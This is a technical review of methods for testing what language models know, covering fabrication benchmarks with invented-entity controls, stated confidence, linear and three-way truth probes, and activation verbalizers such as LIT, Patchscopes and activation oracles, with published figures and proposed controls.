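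The share of replies that treated the invented thing as real ranged from 6.9% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86.4% for Mistral 7B. For comparison, Bang and colleagues asked short factual questions based on Wikipedia, and made requests for longer answers about its more prominent pages. They assumed that the models had read Wikipedia in training, so they counted refusals of these questions as errors. The d-prime columns below use the two sets in turn as the known questions:

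| | Accepts invented things | Refuses short questions | Refuses longer requests | d-prime, short | d-prime, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 8.9% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 22.7% | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 1.9 |

GPT-4o separates real from invented things better than Llama 3.1 8B on either set of real things, although Llama looks much more reliable if judged only by its acceptance rate. Llama also refused most of the short questions about real things. The absolute values are much less certain than this comparison, because neither set closely matches the requests about invented things, and Llama 3.1 8B may not know many of the short answers, in which case it was right to refuse. The 0.1% figures amount to about one refusal in 750 requests.

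Acceptance rates also differed greatly by type of name. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the recombined names but only 18.7% of the names generated by language models. The two sets also cover different subjects, so the gap could be because a Latin species name looks authentic or because the model is more cautious about unfamiliar shops. In either case, an average over both sets doesn't represent the acceptance rate for either one.

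A fine-tuning study shows how training can change a model's caution without making it better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, trained versions of Qwen 3 4B to follow instructions. For one version they used Recall Rewrite, which checks whether the untuned model can recall each claim in the example answers. It removes the claims the model can't recall, and may substitute a refusal if too little is left.

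They then tested the versions on UnknownBench, which Genglin Liu and colleagues published in 2024. It pairs answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones. Some assume a false relation between real things, some ask about invented concepts, and some are real questions with nouns replaced by invented concepts. The published precision and recall figures imply these changes from standard training to Recall Rewrite:

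| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 43% → 36% | 12% → 23% | 1.4 → 1.1 |
| Invented concepts | 56% → 34% | 12% → 27% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Replaced nouns | 49% → 21% | 24% → 47% | 0.7 → 0.9 |

Becker and colleagues report that refusal behaviour improved, based on a rise in the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on all three sets, but they acknowledge that false refusals also increased. For invented concepts, d-prime suggests that the model fabricated less only because it was more cautious, and that it got no better at telling which concepts were real.

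### Results from newer models

A low fabrication rate doesn't always come from general caution. *Refusing the Impossible* tests 17 open-weight models, including several released in 2026, and pairs its impossible requests with solvable ones. The models had no access to the registries that list real software packages, and they wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests.

Models with up to 7 billion parameters had a fabrication rate of 88% on plausible but nonexistent packages and features, compared with 61% for models with at least 80 billion. When asked for help with one such package, "dotenv-vault-lite" for JavaScript, 16 of the 17 models wrote code for it. MiniMax-M3, a 2026 model with 428 billion parameters, had a rate of 31% and refused no solvable requests, but it failed to finish its reply to 28 of the benchmark's 361 prompts.

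The framing of a request affects how often models fabricate, even when every version assumes the package exists. Models fabricated on 64% of impossible requests framed as writing internal documentation, compared with 44% of those framed as a quick question. Each request appeared in only one framing, so differences between tasks could contribute to this gap, but the order of the framings stayed the same after adjustment for request type. A control that uses only casual questions may therefore understate errors in routine work.

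In 19% of fabrications, the reply included a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but still supplied the code. Among the three models with the lowest fabrication rates, 29% of fabrications included such a warning. An experimenter who searches replies for expressions of doubt would wrongly count these replies as abstentions.

The closest evidence on the strongest closed models concerns false premises and real questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results from Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) scored 80.0% for honesty about false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

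Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without reference material. Mythos 5.1 abstained less and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. This would happen if it had become more willing to answer without becoming better at judging what it knows. The questions were about real things, so the result doesn't give a false report rate for invented ones.

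Web search changes what such a test measures. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. Abstaining makes the chatbot safer to use, but it isn't evidence that the model recognises the limits of what it learned in training.

### Asking for a confidence number

A model's stated confidence can work well when the questions have answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. These figures are imprecise because the first model made only nine errors and the second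 only eight. Rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning also moved the scores of 4% to 9% of the answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.28 and 0.36 for stated confidence in four small open models, which means that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. Confidence was highest for plausible fabrications, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, and only moderate for ordinary facts. The models expressed more uncertainty about plainly unknowable things, such as what is in the next room. Stated confidence would have looked much more reliable if the control had included only unknowable questions of this kind.

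Part of the reversal may come from the scoring. Mason and Anand's main experiment counts an abstention on an unknowable question as correct. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models almost always attach a confidence near zero to refusals. If correct refusals enter the AUC as accurate answers with very low confidence, they lower it even when the model behaves well. But this can't explain why confidence peaked on plausible fabrications.

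*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) added up the confidence that Qwen3-8B gave to alternative answers to the same question, and found that the total tended to be higher when the model had answered incorrectly. A model that accepts almost any claim about a subject it doesn't know may also accept an answer it made up. Many small models hardly vary their stated confidence at all. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked only for a percentage.

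Repeating the question is not a reliable remedy. Meyer and colleagues found that agreement among three further answers predicted correctness less well than the stated number did, with AUCs of 0.765 and 0.790. All three further answers matched the original wrong answer for four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second model's eight.

### What each kind of question can be trusted for

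The false report rate limits how much a positive reply can prove. If Gemini 2.5 Pro always replied positively about things it knew, an explanation of a term would multiply the odds that it knows the term by 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 3, and a "yes" to the existence question would multiply them by about 35. For entities, a "yes" would multiply the odds by only about 3. The real values are lower if the model sometimes declines to answer about things it knows.

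Existence questions are therefore useful for checking whether a model recognises a name, provided the experimenter has measured the false report rate for that kind of name. They don't show what else the model knows. A model may recognise a festival without knowing when it began, or a politician without knowing that they resigned last month.

An experimenter can ask whether a thing exists and ask a question about it in separate conversations, then count a report only if the model both accepts the thing as real and answers the question. The false report rate under this rule can't exceed the lower of the rates for the two questions. For GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, the rule would reduce false reports about the places of invented entities from 80.4% to at most 4.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it guarantees only a reduction from 36.2% to at most 29.3%. The experimenter also needs to measure the hit rate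 again under this rule, because a model may deny the existence of rare real things that it could have described.

When the experimenter can check the answer, questions with narrow answers, such as dates, are better than requests for explanations. A correct date that is hard to predict is good evidence of knowledge, but the model may have inferred an accurate explanation from the name alone. When nobody can check the date, getting one from the model proves little without a control on the same model, because failure rates on dates of invented entities ranged from 1.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 77.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

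Confidence numbers are best for choosing which answers about well-documented subjects to check first, and should not be used to decide whether an unfamiliar name is real. Abstentions help predict how a model will respond to similar questions, but they are weak evidence of ignorance if the model also refuses many questions about material it has probably read. Experimenters also can't count on models to abstain when they are ignorant, since GPT-OSS-120B attempted most questions about events after its measured cutoff.

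## Testing probes that read truth from activations

A truth probe classifies a statement as true or false from the target model's activations instead of its reply, so it could reveal knowledge that a cautious model declines to state. But if the probe was trained only on facts that the model knows, nobody can predict how it will classify a statement about something the model has never encountered.

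### How a linear truth probe works

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on LLaMA 2 models using simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". To choose which activations to probe, they swapped activations between a prompt stating that Toronto is in Canada and one stating that Chicago is in Canada. Swaps at the end of the statement, including its full stop, changed how likely the model was to label it "TRUE" or "FALSE", so they used activations from there as the probes' inputs.

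A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = θ · x + β

Here x is the list of activations, θ the list of weights and β the constant. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". The simplest way to get the weights is to subtract one average from another:

θ = (average activations of true statements) − (average activations of false statements)

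Suppose a model had only two activations. If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2), the weights are (2, −1). A constant of −2.5 puts the dividing line halfway between the two averages, so the average true statement scores 2.5 and the average false one −2.5.

Marks and Tegmark chose statements that the models very likely understood, to study how models represent truth rather than how much they know. A probe trained on such statements sees no examples of unknown facts. In the toy model, a statement about an invented city might have activations of (6, 5), which resemble neither group. Its score is 4.5, so the probe classifies it as true with more apparent confidence than the average true statement.

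### Support for a statement and for its negation

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a probe needs a third answer. They define all three by how strongly the model's knowledge, K, supports a statement φ and its negation:

- true, if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false, if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither, if both values are below their thresholds

The thresholds ζ and ξ can take any value above 0, up to and including 1. A model that knows where Riga is strongly supports "Riga is in Latvia", but a model that has never encountered Staakess or Marbate gives little support to the claim that one is in the other, or to its denial.

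Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that two-way probes instead assume

P(φ | K) = 1 − P(not φ | K)

so that weak support for a statement automatically counts as strong support for its negation. This is a slightly unfair description, because the equation holds for any ordinary probability. If both thresholds were 0.9, a statement with a probability of 0.5 would still count as neither, and a two-way probe could in principle signal ignorance with a score near the dividing line. But a middling score can also mean that the probe can't tell true from false at that point in the model, and as the toy example shows, an unknown statement may not score near the line at all.

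### Letting a two-way probe withhold its verdict

To test two-way probes fairly, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to add an option to abstain. This method computes the same kind of p-value as Bashari and colleagues' outlier test, but a separate one for each label. It measures how badly the probe's score fits each label, compares this with a calibration set of statements whose correct labels the experimenter knows, and rejects any label that fits unusually badly.

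With 99 calibration statements and the study's 10% setting, the label "true" survives if at least ten calibration statements fit their own labels no better than the new statement fits "true". The probe classifies the statement only if exactly one label survives. If new statements come from the same population as the calibration set, the correct label survives at least 90% of the time on average.

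That guarantee doesn't cover invented cities, because the calibration set for the two-way probes contained only true and false statements. The measured fit also keeps improving as the score moves away from the dividing line, so the invented city that scored 4.5 fits "true" better than most true statements do. The probe can therefore abstain only when the score is near the line.

### Results on invented cities, drugs and words

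Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They wrote 7,252 statements about where cities are, 6,903 about what drugs treat and 8,500 about what words mean. The "neither" statements are about names from their letter-chain generator, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Roughly half the statements in each dataset are negations.

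They tested three kinds of two-way probe. One uses the difference between averages, TTPD also takes account of whether a statement is negated, and supervised PCA compresses the activations before classifying them. For comparison, they put each statement to the model as a multiple-choice question with options for "neither". These are the results for city statements and the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with the three-way probe in the last row:

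| | True statements called true | False statements called false | Invented, called true | Invented, called false | Invented, "neither" or no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 98% | 97% | 6% | 45% | 49% |
| Difference of averages | 89% | 93% | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| TTPD | 86% | 94% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Supervised PCA | 86% | 93% | 47% | 49% | 4% |
| Three-way probe | 85% | 87% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

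The difference-of-averages probe gives a verdict on 98% of statements about real cities and 98% of statements about invented ones, so getting a verdict from it is no evidence that Gemma knows anything about the city. Testing only on real cities would miss this, because the probe looks good on them. Asking Gemma directly works better, because Gemma gives a verdict on all the statements about real cities but only about half the statements about invented ones.

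Some of the "false" classifications could be reasonable. Two words picked at random are rarely synonyms, so a model that has never encountered "kharter" or "greging" can still infer that they probably don't mean the same thing. This contextual inference would lead a probe to classify the statement that they are synonyms as false and its negation as true.

But it can't explain the results for the difference-of-averages probe on Gemma. The invented statements come in pairs, one saying that a city is in a country and the other that it is not, and both go into the same part of the data. A probe that called exactly one of each pair true would call 50% of the statements true. This one called 79% true, so it must have called both statements true in at least 57% of the pairs. For TTPD the figure is at least 95%. An experimenter can easily catch such errors by probing every statement along with its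 negation and counting the probe as reporting knowledge only when it gives opposite verdicts.

Gemma is one of the worst cases. For Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a medical version of Llama, the difference-of-averages probe gave no verdict on 42% of the invented statements on the same cities, but it still produced false reports of knowledge on more than half of them.

The probes also label text before it makes a claim that could be true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied the difference-of-averages probe to Llama 3 8B word by word, and it confidently labelled words such as "the" and "city" that came before the country's name. When they followed a false statement with a question asking whether it was correct, the probe's label changed from false at the statement's full stop to true at the question mark. Unfinished sentences such as "The city of Tokyo is in" are therefore a simple extra control,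 because they are neither true nor false.

### A probe with a third answer

The three-way probe in the table, sAwMIL, has three linear classifiers, which respectively separate true, false, and invented statements from all others. A final step combines their scores into three probabilities, and conformal prediction again determines whether to withhold the verdict.

It also reads every token instead of only the last. Training starts from the assumption that at least one token in, say, a true statement carries the signal of truth, without specifying which. A preliminary classifier scores all the tokens. The highest-scoring ones become examples of truth if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The final classifier trains on these tokens, with the others as counterexamples.

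On test statements from the dataset it was trained on, the probe made very few false knowledge reports. It labeled between 0% and 3% of the invented statements true or false across all 48 combinations of model and dataset. The tradeoff is that it also left some real statements unclassified, including about 11% of the real city statements for Gemma.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested the probe on datasets it had not trained on. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every classification is correct and 0 if the classifications are no better than random. These averages over the 16 models count every statement, including those on which the probe would normally withhold a verdict:

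| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The sAwMIL probe transfers to new datasets much better than the two-way probes, whose average scores there range from 0.21 to 0.62. Most of that advantage seems to come from having a third class rather than from the more elaborate training. A simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token averaged 0.61, 0.74 and 0.77 when trained on cities, drugs and words respectively, compared with 0.63, 0.76 and 0.81 for sAwMIL. The published lead of sAwMIL is larger because its headline scores exclude statements on which it abstained, while the simpler classifier had to classify every statement.

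sAwMIL does have a clear advantage when nobody knows where the claim ends. The simpler classifier's averages fall to between 0.24 and 0.40 when it has to use all the tokens, whereas sAwMIL's hardly change. But this comparison is hard on the simpler classifier, which takes the class with the highest score on any token and so can go wrong because of a single misleading word.

Each of these figures comes from the layer that gave the best result on that test. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the city probe's best layer was 56% of the way through the model when tested on cities and 44% of the way through when tested on drugs. Someone applying the probe to new statements would not know which layer to choose, so they should expect somewhat lower accuracy. As with a threshold, the experimenter should choose the layer using one set of control questions and measure the error rate on another.

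### Whether the probe detects ignorance or invented names

All the training examples for "neither" contained invented names, and none of the others did. A probe could therefore learn to recognise the names without detecting whether the model's knowledge supports the statement.

The probe may even have memorised particular names. The city dataset has 876 pairings of an invented city with an invented country but only 219 invented cities, so each city appears with about four countries. In the paper's examples, Staakess is in both Marbate and Soldovadago. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept each pairing within one part of the data, but did not keep all of a city's pairings together. If they assigned the pairings at random, about nine in ten test statements about invented cities name a city that the probe saw in training.

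Memorised names can't explain the results across datasets, because Staakess doesn't appear in the training data of a probe trained on words. But all three datasets use names from the same kind of letter chain, so the probe may have learned what such names have in common. The correlation coefficient also combines errors of every kind, so these averages don't show how often the transferred probe classified an invented statement as true or false.

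The results for real drugs are more worrying. Llama 3.2 3B is the smallest model in the study, and it almost certainly hasn't learned the use of every drug in a specialist database. If "neither" meant a lack of support, the probe should have answered "neither" for many real drugs. It did so for at most 1% of the statements about them with this model, and at most 2% with any of the 16 models. The probe withheld its verdict about 20% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B, which may reflect some ignorance, but it hardly ever answered "neither" unless the names were invented.

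This happens because every one of the probe's training statements about a real drug was labelled "true" or "false", whether or not the model had learned the fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier probes for using labels based on what people know instead of what the model knows, but their own probe has the same problem for real statements.

They also tested whether the directions the probes found affect the model's output. They shifted the activations along each direction just before the model completed a statement, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. With the stronger of two shifts, the standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for the difference of averages. For sAwMIL, they used only the direction that separates true statements from the rest, so the result is not evidence about "neither".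 TTPD had nearly as large an effect but called 98% of Gemma's invented city statements true, which shows that a probe can find a direction that influences the model's answers and still fail a known-unknown control.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites, because the directions for the two are far from opposite. The third class, invented statements, probably contributes to this. The "true" and "false" classifiers both had to reject these statements, so both directions may point partly away from them, which would make the two less opposed.

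### Control tasks with random labels

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang used an older check for how much a probe can memorise. They studied probes that read grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from activations. They also gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Because the labels were random, the probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which label. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the accuracy on this "control task" from the accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead use "selectivity" to mean a probe's ability to avoid calling "neither" statements true or false.

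A control task could test whether the probe can memorise the repeated city names. An experimenter could give every city a random label, split the statements as before, and train the probe to predict the labels. High accuracy on the test statements would mean that the probe can memorise names, which might partly explain its near-perfect results on invented cities.

Random labels can't replace a known-unknown control, because they test what the probe can learn by itself, not how it classifies statements about facts missing from the target model. A probe with too little capacity to memorise anything could still classify every statement about Staakess as true.

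### Unknown facts about familiar things

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are only a stand-in for real ignorance, and that someone needs to check whether models represent the two in the same way. They suggest using temporal holdouts, which are facts from after the training cutoff, or texts that reflect human uncertainty.

A temporal holdout can use names that the model knows well. Suppose two famous tennis players met in a final after the model's cutoff. The statement that the first player won contains no invented name, but the model doesn't know whether it is true. If the three-way probe labels most statements like this "neither", and labels similar statements about earlier finals "true" or "false", it must be detecting more than strange names. If it labels statements about the new finals "true" or "false" too, its "neither" class doesn't cover unknown facts about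 familiar people.

The events need to be close contests. Most things that could have happened last month did not, so a model has good reason to doubt that a particular politician resigned, and a "false" verdict would be reasonable. The statements should also leave out dates, which could give the probe a shortcut.

Withheld facts allow an even closer comparison because the wording of the test statement stays the same. An experimenter can teach one copy of a model that Staakess is in Marbate, leave another copy untaught, and train a separate probe on each copy using other statements. The probe's label for the taught fact should change from "neither" in the untaught copy to "true" in the taught copy. If the label is still "neither" in the taught copy, even though that copy correctly answers direct questions about Staakess, the probe is probably responding to the name.

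### Ranking answers instead of judging statements

*Inside-Out* uses a linear probe to look for knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. The probe scores possible answers to a question, and the paper measures knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

If a question has two correct phrasings and three wrong answers, there are six pairs. A scoring method that ranks five of them correctly gets 0.83.

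The study used about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who made a product, which label a musician recorded for and who wrote a book. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 9B, and added the correct answer if it was missing. It then compared the probe's scores with three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true when asked.

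In all three models, the probe found more knowledge than any external method. The relative gap averaged 40%, and was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

None of the test questions is unknowable by design. They all come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so the models could have read the answers. Without a control, part of the gap could come from the probe's training on about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, which the external methods did not have. The probe may have learned general signs of a correct answer, such as a spouse's name that suits the other person's nationality. The added answers could also stand out because they come from a database and the rest from a language model.

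To measure this, an experimenter could run the same procedure on invented people, giving each a spouse drawn at random from a list of real names and adding that name to the model's own guesses. The model can't know the answer, so an average K clearly above 0.5 would mean the probe scores names from the list higher because of how they look. Testing real marriages from after the training cutoff would also show how much the probe gains from plausible guesses about nationality.

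The same control would help interpret the 9%, because some answer always ranks first, even when the model knows nothing about the question. If the probe also ranked the randomly drawn spouse first for 4% of the invented people, nearly half of the cases that look like deeply hidden knowledge could be errors of the method.

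## Testing methods that turn activations into sentences

A truth probe can only return one of its labels or rank the answers it receives. A verbalizer is a language model, so it can name the town, the spouse or the secret word, which helps an experimenter who doesn't know in advance what to look for. But when it is given a question along with the activations, it may also answer from its own knowledge. Its answer then seems to describe the target model but reflects only what the verbalizer knows.

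### How a verbalizer receives activations

The target model processes some text, such as "My name is Gravos Brixuna", and the experimenter copies the model's activations from one layer. A second model receives these activations inside its own prompt, next to a question or an unfinished sentence, and answers the question or completes the sentence.

Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training when the two models are copies of each other, because both use activations in the same way. Li and colleagues gave the second copy the phrase "The country of origin for x", replaced its activation at x with the target's activation for the last token of the name, and let it continue. They did this separately at each of the 32 layers of the second copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and counted a question as answered correctly if any of the 32 outputs contained the right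 answer.

Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions from activations. Each training example combines activations from a conversation, a question such as what tone the assistant will take, and the correct answer. LIT receives the activations of every token in the text and gives a single answer.

Activation oracles are trained verbalizers too, but with a much broader diet. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. About 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the text before or after the point where the activations came from, 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, and 64,000 are LIT's questions about conversations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, and the code adds the target's activation to the oracle's own at that position:

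new activation = h + |h| × (v ÷ |v|)

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the target's, and the bars stand for length. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the code shrinks v to (0, 5) and adds it to h to get (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of v at a size it can process. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h instead of adding to it, the activations at these positions grew about 100,000-fold during training.

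### Benchmarks that a model can pass from the text alone

Earlier work tested verbalizers on facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a product's maker. In the currency test, the target reads a text that mentions a country, and the verbalizer has to name that country's currency. A correct answer may come from the target's activations, but the verbalizer may instead have identified the country from the activations and supplied the currency from its own training.

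Li and colleagues checked this by giving a model the original text and the question, with no activations at all. These are the average scores over six kinds of fact:

| | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

LIT beat the text-only model on some kinds of fact. With Llama, it named athletes' sports correctly 84% of the time, against 76% for the text-only model, but it did worse on the countries that dishes come from (45% against 58%). The same model is both the target and the one answering, so both know the same facts, such as countries' currencies. These questions therefore can't be used to test whether LIT ignores what the target knows, and the averages don't prove that it does.

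Li and colleagues tested whether activations contain enough of the text for this shortcut by training another copy of Llama to reconstruct the text from them. When it was given the activations of every token, its reconstructions were almost perfect. In "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", for example, only a capital letter changed. When it was given a single activation, it got the gist roughly right but the details wrong, turning the same phrase into "The team moved to their new stadium at Toyota Center in 2007". An ordinary Llama that answered from the full reconstructions also averaged 64%.

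Researchers call this shortcut text inversion. It makes a verbalizer look informative on any question that somebody could answer by reading the target's input.

### The three versions of PersonaQA

A better test needs facts that are in the target but not in the text or in the verbalizer. Li and colleagues built one by inventing 72 people, each with a country and five favourites (a food, a drink, a sport, a music genre and a board game). They trained the target on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. At test time the target's input was only "My name is" and the name, so the text contained none of the answers.

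The set, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the natural one, the attributes suit the names. In the shuffled one, they go to the wrong people. In the fantasy one, both names and attributes are made up. The scores are for country of origin with Llama:

| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Mohammad Aziz: Pakistan, cricket | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz: France, skiing | 2% | 9% | 3% |
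| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna: Veloria, zephyrball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's score fell from 72% on the natural version to 3% with the names shuffled. Without the shuffled version, the 72% would look like a success. It is twice the score for guessing from the text, but much of that gap probably comes from how the two models write. Li and colleagues looked for the answer only in the first 20 tokens, which the text-only model often filled with preamble, whereas LIT had learned in training to answer briefly.

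Li and colleagues also compared LIT's answers for the target that had learned the shuffled facts with the original, unshuffled facts. LIT gave the original country 94% of the time. For a target that had learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, LIT would typically have output Pakistan. It gave the original countries even more often for this target than for the one that had actually learned them.

This doesn't show where "Pakistan" came from. The target is also a Llama model, and its activations for the name may still encode the usual association with Pakistan, so a faithful verbalizer could pick it up. Either way, the sentence is a wrong description of what the target learned about this person.

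Patchscopes did better on the shuffled version for sports (24%) and board games (27%), but repeated guessing, rather than access to the target, could explain most of this result. Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times without any activations, again counting a success if any answer was right, and it scored 19% on both topics.

Both methods scored zero on the fantasy version even though the target had learned 86% of the countries, so they missed knowledge that was there. The zeros don't show whether the methods also made false reports, because a verbalizer that confidently and wrongly said "Norway" every time would have scored zero too.

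### The reversed test

One explanation for the zeros is that a verbalizer can't produce "Veloria" if it was never trained on the word. Li and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer on the fantasy world too. They created a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers per attribute, trained the target on all 200 and the verbalizer on 160, and tested on the other 40. Both methods then scored well above zero. On its own, this result suggests that a verbalizer needs only the right vocabulary to read the target's knowledge.

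They then reversed the arrangement. This is the Brixuna experiment, in which only the verbalizer had learned the names in the questions and a faithful reading would score zero. Here are its results for all six attributes, beside those for the taught target:

| | Verbalizer's own accuracy | Patchscopes, target taught | Patchscopes, target untaught | LIT, target taught | LIT, target untaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
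| Country | 14% | 18% | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| Food | 93% | 35% | 38% | 25% | 45% |
| Drink | 73% | 33% | 34% | 33% | 28% |
| Music | 66% | 47% | 42% | 23% | 23% |
| Sport | 97% | 34% | 35% | 15% | 26% |
| Board game | 69% | 43% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Average | 69% | 35% | 37% | 24% | 27% |

The scores were, if anything, slightly higher when the target knew nothing. For each method, the average score when the target knew the fact was about 0.9 times the average when it did not, so a correct-looking answer from either method would barely change the odds that the target knows the fact.

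The first column shows how often the verbalizer gave the assigned answer when Li and colleagues prompted it directly, before they trained it to read activations. It had hardly learned the countries. (The 86% above is for the target in the smaller experiment.) LIT's 12% for countries is therefore about what a model would get by picking one of ten at random. But the verbalizer had learned 93% of the foods, and LIT named the right one 45% of the time with a single answer per question, which is too often to be chance unless one food was much more common than the others. Most likely, LIT recovered the person's name from the activations and gave the food it had learned for that person.

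If this worked perfectly, the score for sport would have been near 97% instead of 26%. The verbalizer must often have failed to recover the unfamiliar name, or lost some of its knowledge when it was trained to read activations. Because Patchscopes gets 32 attempts at each question, nobody can tell which of its correct answers come from recall and which from lucky guesses.

### How much the reversed test proves

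The two conditions are not perfectly matched, because the verbalizer had learned the names used with the untaught target but not the forty used with the taught one. Another run would show how much of each score comes from guessing. It would use the untaught target's activations for the forty unseen names, so that neither model has learned the answer. Subtracting that run's score from the taught target's score would give a fairer estimate of what the verbalizer reads from the activations.

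Verbalizers may also score low with the taught target because its activations barely contain the answer, in which case even an ideal verbalizer would mostly miss it. A model that has just read "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not need to compute his favourite drink. Li and colleagues trained simple probes on the same activations, and these reached only 18% to 38%, much like the verbalizers. A lack of information in the activations could explain the low scores, but not why verbalizers also give answers about a target that was never taught the facts.

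Small differences in the Patchscopes figures mean little, because the Patchscopes average rose from 38% to 49% when Li and colleagues reran their benchmark tests one after another instead of in parallel. All the models have about 8 billion parameters, and the results could improve or worsen with size. A larger verbalizer may read activations better, but it also has more knowledge of its own to answer with.

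The strongest objection to the reversed test is that it is artificial, but it does match cases where the verbalizer knows things the target doesn't. In normal use, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and is taught no extra facts, so the target knows most of what the verbalizer knows. If the verbalizer answers "Paris" from memory, its report about the target will usually still be true. But suppose a developer has trained a model to lose some dangerous knowledge and checks the result with a verbalizer built from the original model. The verbalizer still has the knowledge and the target may not, as in the reversed test. If the verbalizer fills in the answer from memory, a successful removal would appear to have failed.

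The wording of a question can also influence the answer. In one test, the target's input was about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the prompt to LIT stated that the official currency must be the shekel. LIT's output repeated this error. When the prompt suggested the forint but expressed uncertainty, LIT's output corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. A control should therefore use the same questions, including any hints, as the investigation it checks.

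Li and colleagues did find one hint of real access. They gave the target a description of a shuffled person that ended "Their name is", and used a verbalizer that had learned only the natural version, in which those attributes belong to different people. The verbalizer got part of the right name up to 14% of the time at the target's late layers, but never the full name. They attribute this to the target being about to write the first name. If so, the verbalizer reported the target's state correctly, but simpler tools can do the same.

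### What activation oracles can recover

Karvonen and colleagues designed their tests so that text inversion alone wouldn't be enough to pass them. In one test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, and the prompts did not contain the word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

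This counts in the oracles' favour because the verbalizer in the reversed test had learned the same facts and could answer from memory. An oracle that has never seen the copy trained on "moon" has no memory linking that copy to the word, so it can only read the word or guess it. If it outputs "moon" for that copy and rarely for the others, reading is a much better explanation than guessing.

Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people and real foods, sports and countries. The target models answered open questions about these people with over 80% accuracy. Without being taught any of the facts, the oracles for the open models got about 14% right, while an untrained verbalizer got about 5%. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

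An untrained verbalizer is a poor baseline for guessing, though, because training teaches an oracle to answer briefly and to the point, which raises its score whether it is guessing or reading the activations. A better baseline is the same oracle given activations from a copy of the model that never learned the facts. If the oracle scored 5% on those activations, about nine of the 14 points would reflect something in the taught model, but if it scored 12%, only about two would.

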